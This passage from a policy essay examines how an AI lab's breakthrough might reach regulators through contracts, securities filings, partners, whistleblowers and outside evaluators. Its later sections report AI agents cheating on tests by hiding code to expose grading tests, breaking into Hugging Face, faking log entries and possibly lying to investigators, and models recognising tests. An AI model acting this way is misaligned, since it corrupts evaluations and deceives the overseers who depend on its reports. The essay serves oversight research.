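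So by redacting the definition, Amazon treated the event that could force it to pay $35 billion as immaterial to its shareholders. One argument for this is that Amazon had disclosed the size of the payment and the last date it could come due, and a shareholder might not care which event triggered it. But $35 billion was more than a sixth of the $200 billion Amazon planned to spend on capital projects that year, and nobody can estimate the probability of an event without knowing what it is. If the event was a breakthrough in AI, its definition would also matter to shareholders for reasons beyond the payment.

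Nobody has confirmed that the AGI milestone is in the signed contract. The Information reported the milestone two days before the deal. The companies were still negotiating terms then, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. The signed contract does contain the listing trigger that The Information described, which makes the rest of its account somewhat more credible. Altman's denial covered only deals that stop at AGI.

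Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by 31 July, probably not because of the milestone. OpenAI had made no public filing by then, so the listing trigger could not yet have forced a purchase. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *亞馬遜500億美元投資OpenAI全數到位 取得約5%持股*, reports that Amazon paid although the conditions were still unmet. Citing the Financial Times, it adds that Amazon agreed to invest the full sum after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. If that account is right, the payments are not evidence about AGI. Amazon's shareholders had to rely on unnamed sources for this explanation.

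The redaction matters because a payment can reveal that a lab has reached a milestone, but only to people who know how the milestone is defined. If the hypothetical partner had published its definition, anyone who saw $35 billion leave its accounts would have good reason to suspect that the lab had passed the threshold. The SEC could achieve much of what an AGI disclosure rule would by treating the capability triggers in such contracts as material. Companies would probably respond with vaguer triggers, or with options to pay early, like Amazon's, that disguise the reason for a payment.

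### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC on 1 June 2026, announced the submission that day (Anthropic, 2026), and published the document on 26 October. The SEC's staff could read it almost five months before the public could. The staff had to review the disclosure, but nobody at the SEC had to test a model. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

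Anthropic's IPO filing has 335 pages, of which 93 describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Much of the risk section is routine, but the passages about AI that builds AI are more specific than one might expect. Anthropic wrote that its models produce a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. Misaligned behavior inside the company could undermine that work or damage the training of later models, according to the extracts in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic said such inherited flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reports. Anthropic also wrote that models arriving in the near future could automate much of AI development, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Progress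 could then go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Two of the warnings matter for any duty to disclose. Anthropic told investors that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training, and that it may discover them only after release, once they have caused serious incidents. It also wrote that a model may be aware of being tested, which limits how well the company can judge the model's safety. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects its ability to measure alignment may decline. If these warnings are right, a lab could honestly report nothing on 1 March because it did not know it had built AGI.

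The most useful disclosure came in an amended version. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic wrote it may soon reach its own threshold of "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". Anthropic had not identified any current model as past the threshold, but it was still evaluating. It also admitted that it had not always immediately noticed when its development sped up.

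Anthropic's warning that it "may soon" cross the threshold is far from an announcement of AGI, but investors can hold the company to it. Its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. If a model crosses the threshold in January, Anthropic cannot safely repeat the warning in March, because it would then be a half-truth like the one Alphabet's shareholders complained about. The company's best defense would be that the evaluation was still going on, so a lab that wanted to delay the news would have a reason to prolong the evaluation.

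Wang and Soni noted that Anthropic's draft filing did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. Anthropic apparently also did not disclose how capable its next model already was, though it warned that the model might be dangerous. On 9 November, two weeks after publishing the filing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model. It very likely had that model, or something close to it, in-house when it filed in October, but none of the press accounts of the filing describes what the unreleased model could do.

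Press coverage treated the warnings as extraordinarily frank, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, thought Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" and mentioned existential risk only briefly, while making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Both readings are reasonable. A company can list every conceivable disaster and still give readers little idea of which ones it thinks likely. Lawyers have good reason to write risk factors that way, since a warning protects the company whether or not the event is close.

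Promises made outside the prospectus count too. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz understood the S-1 to commit Anthropic to slowing the frontier only if the rest of the industry did too. The two positions are compatible, because holding back one unsafe model is different from slowing the whole field. Courts often dismiss lofty corporate promises as too vague to mislead anyone. But Amodei said he was speaking "unequivocally", and shareholders would certainly cite his statement if it emerged that he had already approved a rushed release.

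### How late the news could be

Suppose the hypothetical partner is listed and the test takes place on 1 March 2027. The partner hears the result by 3 March and pays by 10 March. Its quarterly report, due on 10 May, 40 days after the quarter ends, will include the $35 billion payment. Shareholders might therefore see the payment 70 days after the test and 114 days before the release, but they would not know what it was for if the partner redacted the definition.

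Even large changes in a company's accounts can be hard to interpret. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Observer notes that about $94.3 billion of this was a non-cash charge, mostly because convertible notes rose in value along with the company. A breakthrough that made a lab more valuable could therefore appear in its accounts as an enormous loss, with nothing to connect the loss to a model.

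Share prices are not much easier to interpret. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed just over $97, down 13 percent from the open but still 17 percent above the offer price. If leaked news about a model moved the price by 5 percent on a day like that, few people would notice. In a later lawsuit, experts could argue for months over how much of the movement the leak caused.

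### Who gets compensation

Securities law compensates people for losses on their investments. If the hypothetical lab falsely denied having a better model in April, an employee might sell 10,000 shares in May at $100, only for the price to reach $130 after the release. She could claim up to $300,000 if she showed that the lab lied knowingly or recklessly and that the lie kept the price down. If the lab had kept quiet instead, she would probably get nothing. An accountant who lost his job to the model in October could claim nothing under these laws, even though he might have retrained if he had known about it in March.

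So far the SEC has mostly used its AI cases to punish exaggeration. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. There is no well-known case against a company for hiding how capable its AI was, perhaps because companies have rarely had a reason to, but a lab that wants to avoid inspections or a pause does have a reason.

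### One story for investors, another for regulators

Securities law could help the public indirectly, because a lab has to describe the same model to regulators and investors. Suppose a lab tells California in its March summary that its new model poses little risk of a cyberattack because the model cannot work alone for more than a few hours. In April the lab sells shares to a pension fund and claims that the model can run a software project unsupervised for a week. Those statements are hard to reconcile, so either the lab has misled the fund, which could sue under Rule 10b-5, or it has made a false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids.

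A conflict between what a lab tells the state and what it tells investors is fairly easy to prove, since nobody has to define AGI or show what the model can do. The two documents are enough to show that at least one of them needs explaining. But a lab with careful lawyers would avoid such a conflict by discussing only danger with the state and only revenue with investors, and both accounts could then be true.

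Someone also has to see both documents, but California must keep the summary confidential, and the pension fund may have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The SEC can demand the lab's own copies once it opens an investigation. Private investors suing for securities fraud usually can't demand them until a judge has refused to dismiss the case, so they would have to draft a convincing complaint without the document that proves their point.

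## What partners and employees know, and whether they can report it

If a lab doesn't report a breakthrough, the regulator might still hear about it from the lab's commercial partner or employees, who could know within days. But both have usually promised to keep the lab's secrets. Both also usually own part of the lab, so they would lose money if their report led to a pause or an investigation.

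### What a partner can see

The best public evidence is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to explain their partnerships. Its staff collected answers and internal documents until September 2024 and published their findings in January 2025. They anonymized much of the detail, so the report often shows that a partner had a certain right without identifying the partner. The contracts have also changed a great deal since then.

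Some partners had a say in how the lab was run. At least one agreement let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. At least one lab could not release a new model itself until it had launched the model on its partner's cloud. With a term like that, the hypothetical partner would certainly hear about the new model before 1 September, though perhaps only a few weeks before.

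Partners could learn much more by working with the lab's technology. Several had access to models or the methods behind them, and some had the right to test or sell what they received. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked in the other's teams, and a company told the FTC that these engineers were "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. An engineer who sits with the hypothetical lab's researchers would probably hear about the 1 March result from them before the lab sent any formal notice.

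A large stake doesn't by itself bring this access. Anthropic told investors that the holders of its non-voting Class N stock are mainly strategic business partners. According to Mint's *Explained*, Amazon can own no more than 12 percent of Anthropic and has no board seat or board observer. Amazon must therefore learn about Anthropic's models mostly through its contracts and the people who work with the lab.

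Whether a partner could recognize a breakthrough depends on its business relationship with the lab. A licensee may receive the model itself, which it can test, and sometimes the research methods, as Microsoft did under its terms with OpenAI. A computing supplier sees how many chips the lab uses, when, and in which data centers, but it usually can't see what the lab runs on them, because cloud contracts and encryption generally keep it out of its customers' data.

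Suppose the 1 March test used 1,000 chips for a full day, or 24,000 chip-hours. The 90-day training run on 100,000 chips used 216 million chip-hours, about 9,000 times as many. A supplier would almost certainly notice the training run, but nothing in the bill would distinguish the test from any other day's work.

The supplier might not notice, either, if the hypothetical lab moved 30,000 chips from customers to its own researchers in March, because the lab's bill would stay the same. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that resource. Serving customers took less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

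As resellers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in that period, according to Mint, so each can see what many of Anthropic's customers buy. But this sales data covers only models already on sale.

### Anthropic's computing contracts

Anthropic's deals show how much money can depend on a supplier relationship. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing. Amazon would invest another $5 billion immediately, with an option for up to $20 billion more. In a public filing in October, Anthropic listed its minimum spending with Amazon as $110.0 billion, according to the Hindustan Times.

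The filing also revealed a larger commitment, in which Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for the use of Nvidia chips. This one is more awkward because SpaceXAI, a SpaceX business, develops the rival model Grok.

The table also includes Google and Microsoft. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports their figures from a confidential draft of the filing that Reuters saw. The monthly averages for Google, Microsoft and Amazon are their minimum commitments divided by the number of months.

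| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Monthly payment | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $0.9 billion on average | Only if Amazon materially breaches the contract |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $1.3 billion on average | It must pay any shortfall |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $0.4 billion on average | Only if Microsoft materially breaches and does not fix it |
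| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | About $3.1 billion at full capacity | Largely, with 90 days' notice, according to the draft |

These terms affect how much a supplier would fear a pause. Amazon would lose relatively little computing revenue, because Anthropic must pay the minimum whether or not it uses the chips. SpaceXAI has more to fear, since Anthropic could cancel most of the deal if a pause left Anthropic with chips it didn't need. Ninety days at the full rate would bring SpaceXAI only about $9 billion. All four suppliers would still suffer if a long pause left Anthropic unable to pay.

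Anthropic warned in the draft that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors at once, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, CNA reports.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* found that Anthropic had redacted the total of its purchase commitments from the public filing. Estimates range from $518 billion to $807 billion, but they are not directly comparable because they count different things.

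### What a computing supplier could report

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving computing suppliers a formal role in AI regulation. Suppliers would secure their machines, keep records for governments, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. The paper argues that much of this is possible without reading customers' data. Billing records show how much computing a customer used, and technical signs can suggest what it was for. In a training run, thousands of chips work at a steady high load and mostly exchange data with each other. Serving a model to the public creates outside traffic that rises and falls through the day.

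Training has probably become harder to tell apart from serving users. Labs now do much of their training by letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, and a model attempting tasks looks a lot like one serving users. Agents that work for a lab's own researchers make the two even harder to tell apart.

The hypothetical partner could still have reported the main run. As with the EU notice, the regulator would have heard about the run months before the test but learned nothing about what the model could do. It could then have asked the lab for results every few weeks. Directing the regulator to the right company at about the right time may be the most a supplier's report can achieve.

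The US government came close to requiring reports like this, but only about foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers were and to tell the department when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would not have required reports about an American lab that rented chips from an American supplier.

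The department appears never to have finished the rule. Its reporting requirement relied on President Biden's revoked executive order on AI. The customer-identification requirement came from an older order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so a future administration could revive that requirement more easily. The administration would have to extend it to domestic customers to cover the hypothetical lab.

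### A duty on the partner as well

A joint duty would go further than reports on computing by requiring the lab and its partner each to tell the regulator when a model passed the agreed threshold.

The milestone payment makes this fairly easy to apply to the hypothetical lab. To collect its $35 billion, the lab must notify the partner in writing by 3 March. The law could then give the partner two more days to forward the notice to the regulator. The partner would not have to judge whether the model was AGI. The lab could no longer tell its partner that the model had passed while telling the regulator that it had not.

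A legal duty would also solve the partner's confidentiality problem, because nondisclosure agreements normally allow disclosures that the law requires. A partner that volunteered the same information would risk a lawsuit and would probably lose its access to the lab's work.

American banks already have a similar duty. They must report suspicious transactions by their customers, usually within 30 days, and may not warn the customer. They comply even though they earn money from those customers, partly because the penalties can be enormous. TD Bank agreed in October 2024 to pay about $3 billion over failures in its money-laundering controls. Banks protect themselves by reporting almost anything doubtful, and they file more than four million reports a year. Excessive reporting would be a much smaller problem with AI labs because there are only a handful at the frontier.

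The main weakness of a joint duty is that the partner may want silence as much as the lab does, because a pause would cost it money too. Suppose each company would hide the result 30 percent of the time. If they decide independently, both stay silent 9 percent of the time, but if they agree on what to do, that rises to 30 percent, the same as if only the lab had a duty to disclose.

The partner could also avoid finding out whether the lab has built AGI. It could withdraw its engineers from the lab, give up its right to test unreleased models and replace the capability milestone with a fixed payment date. Each change would reduce its legal risk and leave the public worse off. A law could limit this by also basing the duty on facts that a partner can't avoid learning, such as how much computing it bills for.

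Regulators might be able to discourage a lab and its partner from concealing AGI together by treating the first to report more leniently. Antitrust prosecutors use this method against cartels, where the first company to confess can escape prosecution. It would probably work less well here, because a partner that reported the lab first would still damage its own investment.

On balance, a joint duty seems worth having, mainly because it would add little burden and would create a second set of documents. It would work much less well as a substitute for someone who gains nothing from the lab's success.

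### Several partners instead of one

A lab with four partners has four possible witnesses, and they may not have the same reasons to stay quiet. SpaceXAI would benefit as a competitor if a regulator delayed Anthropic's next model, but as a supplier it might lose $3.1 billion a month. Google and Amazon also develop their own models. A lab would have difficulty persuading all of them to hide the same fact.

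But a lab tells a rival as little as it can. A company in the FTC study described the risk of one partner "cloning" the other's research. An Anthropic researcher would presumably be more careful around SpaceXAI than around Amazon. A rival might also send a regulator exaggerated reports, so the regulator would have to check them before acting.

A lab that divides its computing among several suppliers can hide the total. If it split a run of 8 × 10^26 operations evenly among ten suppliers, each would record 8 × 10^25, and none would reach a reporting threshold of 10^26. One training run is hard to spread across unconnected data centers, so one supplier will usually see most of it. But the everyday use of a finished model, including use by the lab's own researchers, is easy to divide. For a regulator to add up a lab's total, suppliers would have to report amounts below the threshold and identify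 the lab in the same way.

Several partners are probably better than one at revealing that a lab is training a large model, but probably worse at revealing what the training produced, because a lab with many suppliers doesn't have to give any of them deep access.

### OpenAI's departure agreements

Some employees run the tests, so they know things that few partners do. But a lab could use employees' own shares to keep them quiet, as OpenAI showed in 2024.

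Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, which he had already earned. Vox, which broke the story in May 2024, reported that departing employees could lose all their vested equity if they declined to sign or later broke the promise. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed.

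A former employee could breach a non-disparagement clause by saying truthfully that the company was careless, even if they revealed no trade secrets or details of how its models work. The ban on mentioning the agreement also meant that outsiders had no reason to wonder why former employees said so little.

OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. It released former employees from the promise unless it was mutual, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. The threat may still have kept some people quiet, and nobody can count how many.

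That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Employees now have even more at stake. Fortune (2026) estimated before Anthropic's listing that a $1 trillion valuation could make hundreds of its employees millionaires. A listed lab has less power over vested shares, because employees can eventually sell them on the open market. But it can still fire an employee before the rest of her shares vest. An employee with $2 million in shares would also lose $400,000 if her report led to a pause and the share price fell by a fifth.

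### Which reports California protects

On 2 March, an engineer at the hypothetical lab who helped run the test writes to California's attorney general. She says that the model has passed, that the lab is about to collect $35 billion, and that the lab has told no government. She doesn't allege that the model is dangerous or that anyone has broken the law.

SB 53 would not protect the engineer, because her letter fits neither kind of disclosure described here. The act protects a disclosure if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. It also protects employees who report violations of the act itself, however small the danger. Sayidali and colleagues omit this second protection when they criticize the act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk.

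SB 53's special protections might not cover an employee who wants to report, because they apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include much of a safety team, but probably not an engineer who measures general ability or an accountant who prepares the notice to the partner. It would also leave out the partner's engineers at the lab, because the lab doesn't employ them.

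SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the employees it does cover. A lab may not use a contract to prevent a protected disclosure. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, send monthly updates to the employee who made one, and report to their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

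That last rule matters because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the accusation, and an outsider cannot tell which account is right.

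New York's general whistleblower law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. Tam notes that Connecticut has passed an AI law that focuses on internal reporting and whistleblowers. Neither law seems to help someone who reports only that a model is very capable.

### Federal securities law and the EU

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has protected Anthropic's employees since the company's listing. It covers employees of listed companies who report to a supervisor, Congress or a federal agency what they reasonably believe to be fraud on shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. If the hypothetical lab were listed and had falsely told investors that its current product was its best model, the engineer could safely report the false statement and use the test result as evidence. If the lab had told investors nothing about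 which model was its best, she would have no fraud to report.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers employees of private companies, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that they must report to the SEC to qualify. They can earn between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties if the SEC collects more than $1 million. A $50 million penalty would pay between $5 million and $15 million, well above the value of Kokotajlo's equity. But an employee who reports a capability that breaks no rule would get no award, because there would be no penalty to share.

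SEC rules also prohibit companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. A year later, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. No public enforcement action appears to have followed.

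Trade-secret law creates another risk for the engineer. Since 2016, federal law has let people confidentially give a trade secret to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She suspects no violation, so the lab could argue that her letter disclosed a trade secret without permission. The lab might well lose if she revealed only that the model had passed, but few employees would want to be the first to test this in court.

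The EU protects a wider group of people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders and people who work for a company's suppliers. Since August 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. An engineer at the partner's European data center could therefore report that the lab had failed to notify the Commission of a large model. In some cases, such as when authorities have failed to act in time, the directive also protects people who go to the press. But the information they disclose must still concern a breach, or conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules.

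### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would come closer to protecting the engineer. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Senator Coons's office (2025) listed co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* criticizes AI companies for allegedly using restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which it argues deter workers from coming forward.

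The bill would protect workers who report violations of federal law, certain dangers, or security lapses that could let outsiders steal AI technology. A worker could report to Congress, the Justice Department or her boss, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. If the company retaliated, she could win her job back and double her lost pay. An engineer who earned $400,000 and was out of work for a year could win $800,000, well under half of what Kokotajlo had at risk.

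Accounts of the bill's danger test differ. Sayidali and colleagues write that the bill protects anyone who discloses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as protecting disclosures about a company's failure to respond appropriately to such a danger. On the second reading, an employee who disclosed a serious danger might lose protection if a court decided that the lab was already responding appropriately.

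The law that protects government employees already uses the same phrase, "substantial and specific". When the chief of the US Park Police lost her job after warning that staff shortages endangered visitors, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and what kind it was. The engineer's letter would be weak on all three. She doesn't know whether the model will hurt anyone, or when. If the most likely harm is that accountants lose their jobs, that probably isn't a danger to health, safety or national security.

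Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500. He and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly the same text in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A larger House package has its own whistleblower provisions, and Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its co-author Jay Obernolte hoped for a floor vote in December. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Lau and colleagues note that the Democrats will then control both houses, but the bill has supporters in both parties who could easily reintroduce it.

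### How a disclosure duty would protect workers

None of these laws protects an employee who reports only that a model is very capable. To be protected, she would also have to identify some wrongdoing, such as a missed safety review or a false statement to investors, and a court would have to agree with her.

Congress or a state could fix this without rewriting its whistleblower laws. If a statute required the lab to report the result by 3 March, failing to report it by then would break the law. The engineer could then report that violation under California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees in any job, and the trade-secret exception would also apply. She would have to wait for the deadline to pass, so a short deadline would protect her sooner.

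If the duty to disclose AGI existed only in the contract between the lab and its partner, an employee who revealed a breach would have no more protection than she has now, because breaking a contract is not usually a violation of law.

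## How an outsider could check a lab's account

A partner or an employee can tip off a regulator, but somebody then has to find out whether the tip is true. An outsider might have to check a claim that a model has passed a threshold, or discover that a model has passed one when the lab has reported nothing.

When the hypothetical lab's notice arrives on 3 March, the partner has to check the claim to find out whether it owes the lab $35 billion. The lab wants the money, so it will hand over the model and its harness and let the partner's engineers rerun the test. A California official who has heard nothing has a much harder task, because the lab has no reason to help her and she must learn that the model exists before she can ask anyone to test it.

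A regulator could give the official a specific claim to test by requiring the lab to sign a monthly statement that none of its models, finished or not, has passed a listed threshold. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, proposes that outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. A signed denial would suit that method, but it wouldn't tell the official where to look.

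### Testing the model

An outsider with no special access can test only the models on sale. Until 1 September that means the lab's old model, so testing would not reveal the new one. After the release, anyone could show that the new model passes the threshold, but not that the lab had known since March.

Access to the unreleased model would let an outsider check the claim in March, although even a careful test can give an unclear answer. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a version without guardrails, and read the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its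 testers couldn't measure it*.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model sometimes hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests METR would grade it on. In another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
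|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If the hypothetical lab's contract had set the milestone at 24 hours, the model would have failed under METR's standard rule and passed under the other two. Even the failure would be uncertain, because the interval for the standard rule includes 24 hours. The lab and its partner could still end up in court even if each hired an honest expert. They would need to agree before the test on how to score cheating and how much uncertainty to accept.

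METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion partly on long-term trends and partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, so its outside check relied to some extent on the lab's own numbers. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

An outsider who tests one model learns nothing about a better one that the lab withholds. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may come from internal use long before that. If the hypothetical lab invited a tester in August, the tester would confirm the result five months late. If someone demanded a test in March, the lab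 could hand over an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) that scored just below the threshold.

### Reading results and logs

The lab's internal results and logs should show when each test ran, which harness the lab used and how the model scored. An outsider might also find references to models that the lab had never disclosed. But the lab usually chooses which records to hand over, and there may be far too many to read.

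METR ran into both problems when it investigated a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

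OpenAI first supplied only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided a larger set, chosen by a simpler search. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

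An outsider could look for signs that a lab is hiding a model by comparing two sets of records made for different purposes. For example, if a computing supplier billed the lab for a large job in February and the lab's own list of training runs has no matching entry, the outsider could ask the lab what that job was.

Most of the transcripts were too long for METR's team to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. METR caught them making errors, found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review, and could not rule out that they had lied. An investigator would be wise to use another company's model, if the lab allowed it access to the logs. The logs were not entirely reliable either, because the agents under review had faked some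 entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments.

METR could not query the main model behind the attack, which was unreleased and which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. METR could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. By that standard, METR had good access to transcripts and staff but too little access to the models and the training data.

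The inquiry is good evidence that outsiders can reconstruct a known event in about a week on site. But everyone already knew about the break-in when METR arrived, so the inquiry is weak evidence that outsiders could discover an event nobody knew about.

Outsiders have also reviewed labs' assessments of their own risks. In October 2025 and March 2026, METR published reviews of two reports by Anthropic on sabotage by its models. For the first review, METR read the unredacted report and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Such reviewers can find weak arguments, as METR did when it criticized Anthropic's survey of its staff. But they start from the lab's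 document, so they will probably miss a model that the document leaves out.

### Asking the staff

Interviews can turn up facts that nobody wrote down. An outsider looking for a hidden model could ask researchers to name the best model they have used at work. By mid-March, a good number of people at the hypothetical lab would know the answer. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

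The lab can weaken this method by choosing who talks. Apollo now has a team assessing models inside OpenAI, and the team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. The team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to other people. Under these rules, an engineer without approval could not discuss the 1 March test with the team without her employer's knowledge.

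Apollo also can't publish what it learns from interviews without either a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent proof, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is better than nothing, but readers still wouldn't know whether the unconfirmed statement concerned a breakthrough or something trivial.

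Some employees may be afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (*Formosa Deportiva's AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report). One of them wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An outsider can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but this fear would make interviews less useful either way.

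### Working inside the lab

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with continuing access to its models and staff. An evaluator who is there every week can ask follow-up questions and may notice that staff have started using a model that isn't in any of the documents.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI used the phrase "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, which includes a voluntary commitment to outside auditors.

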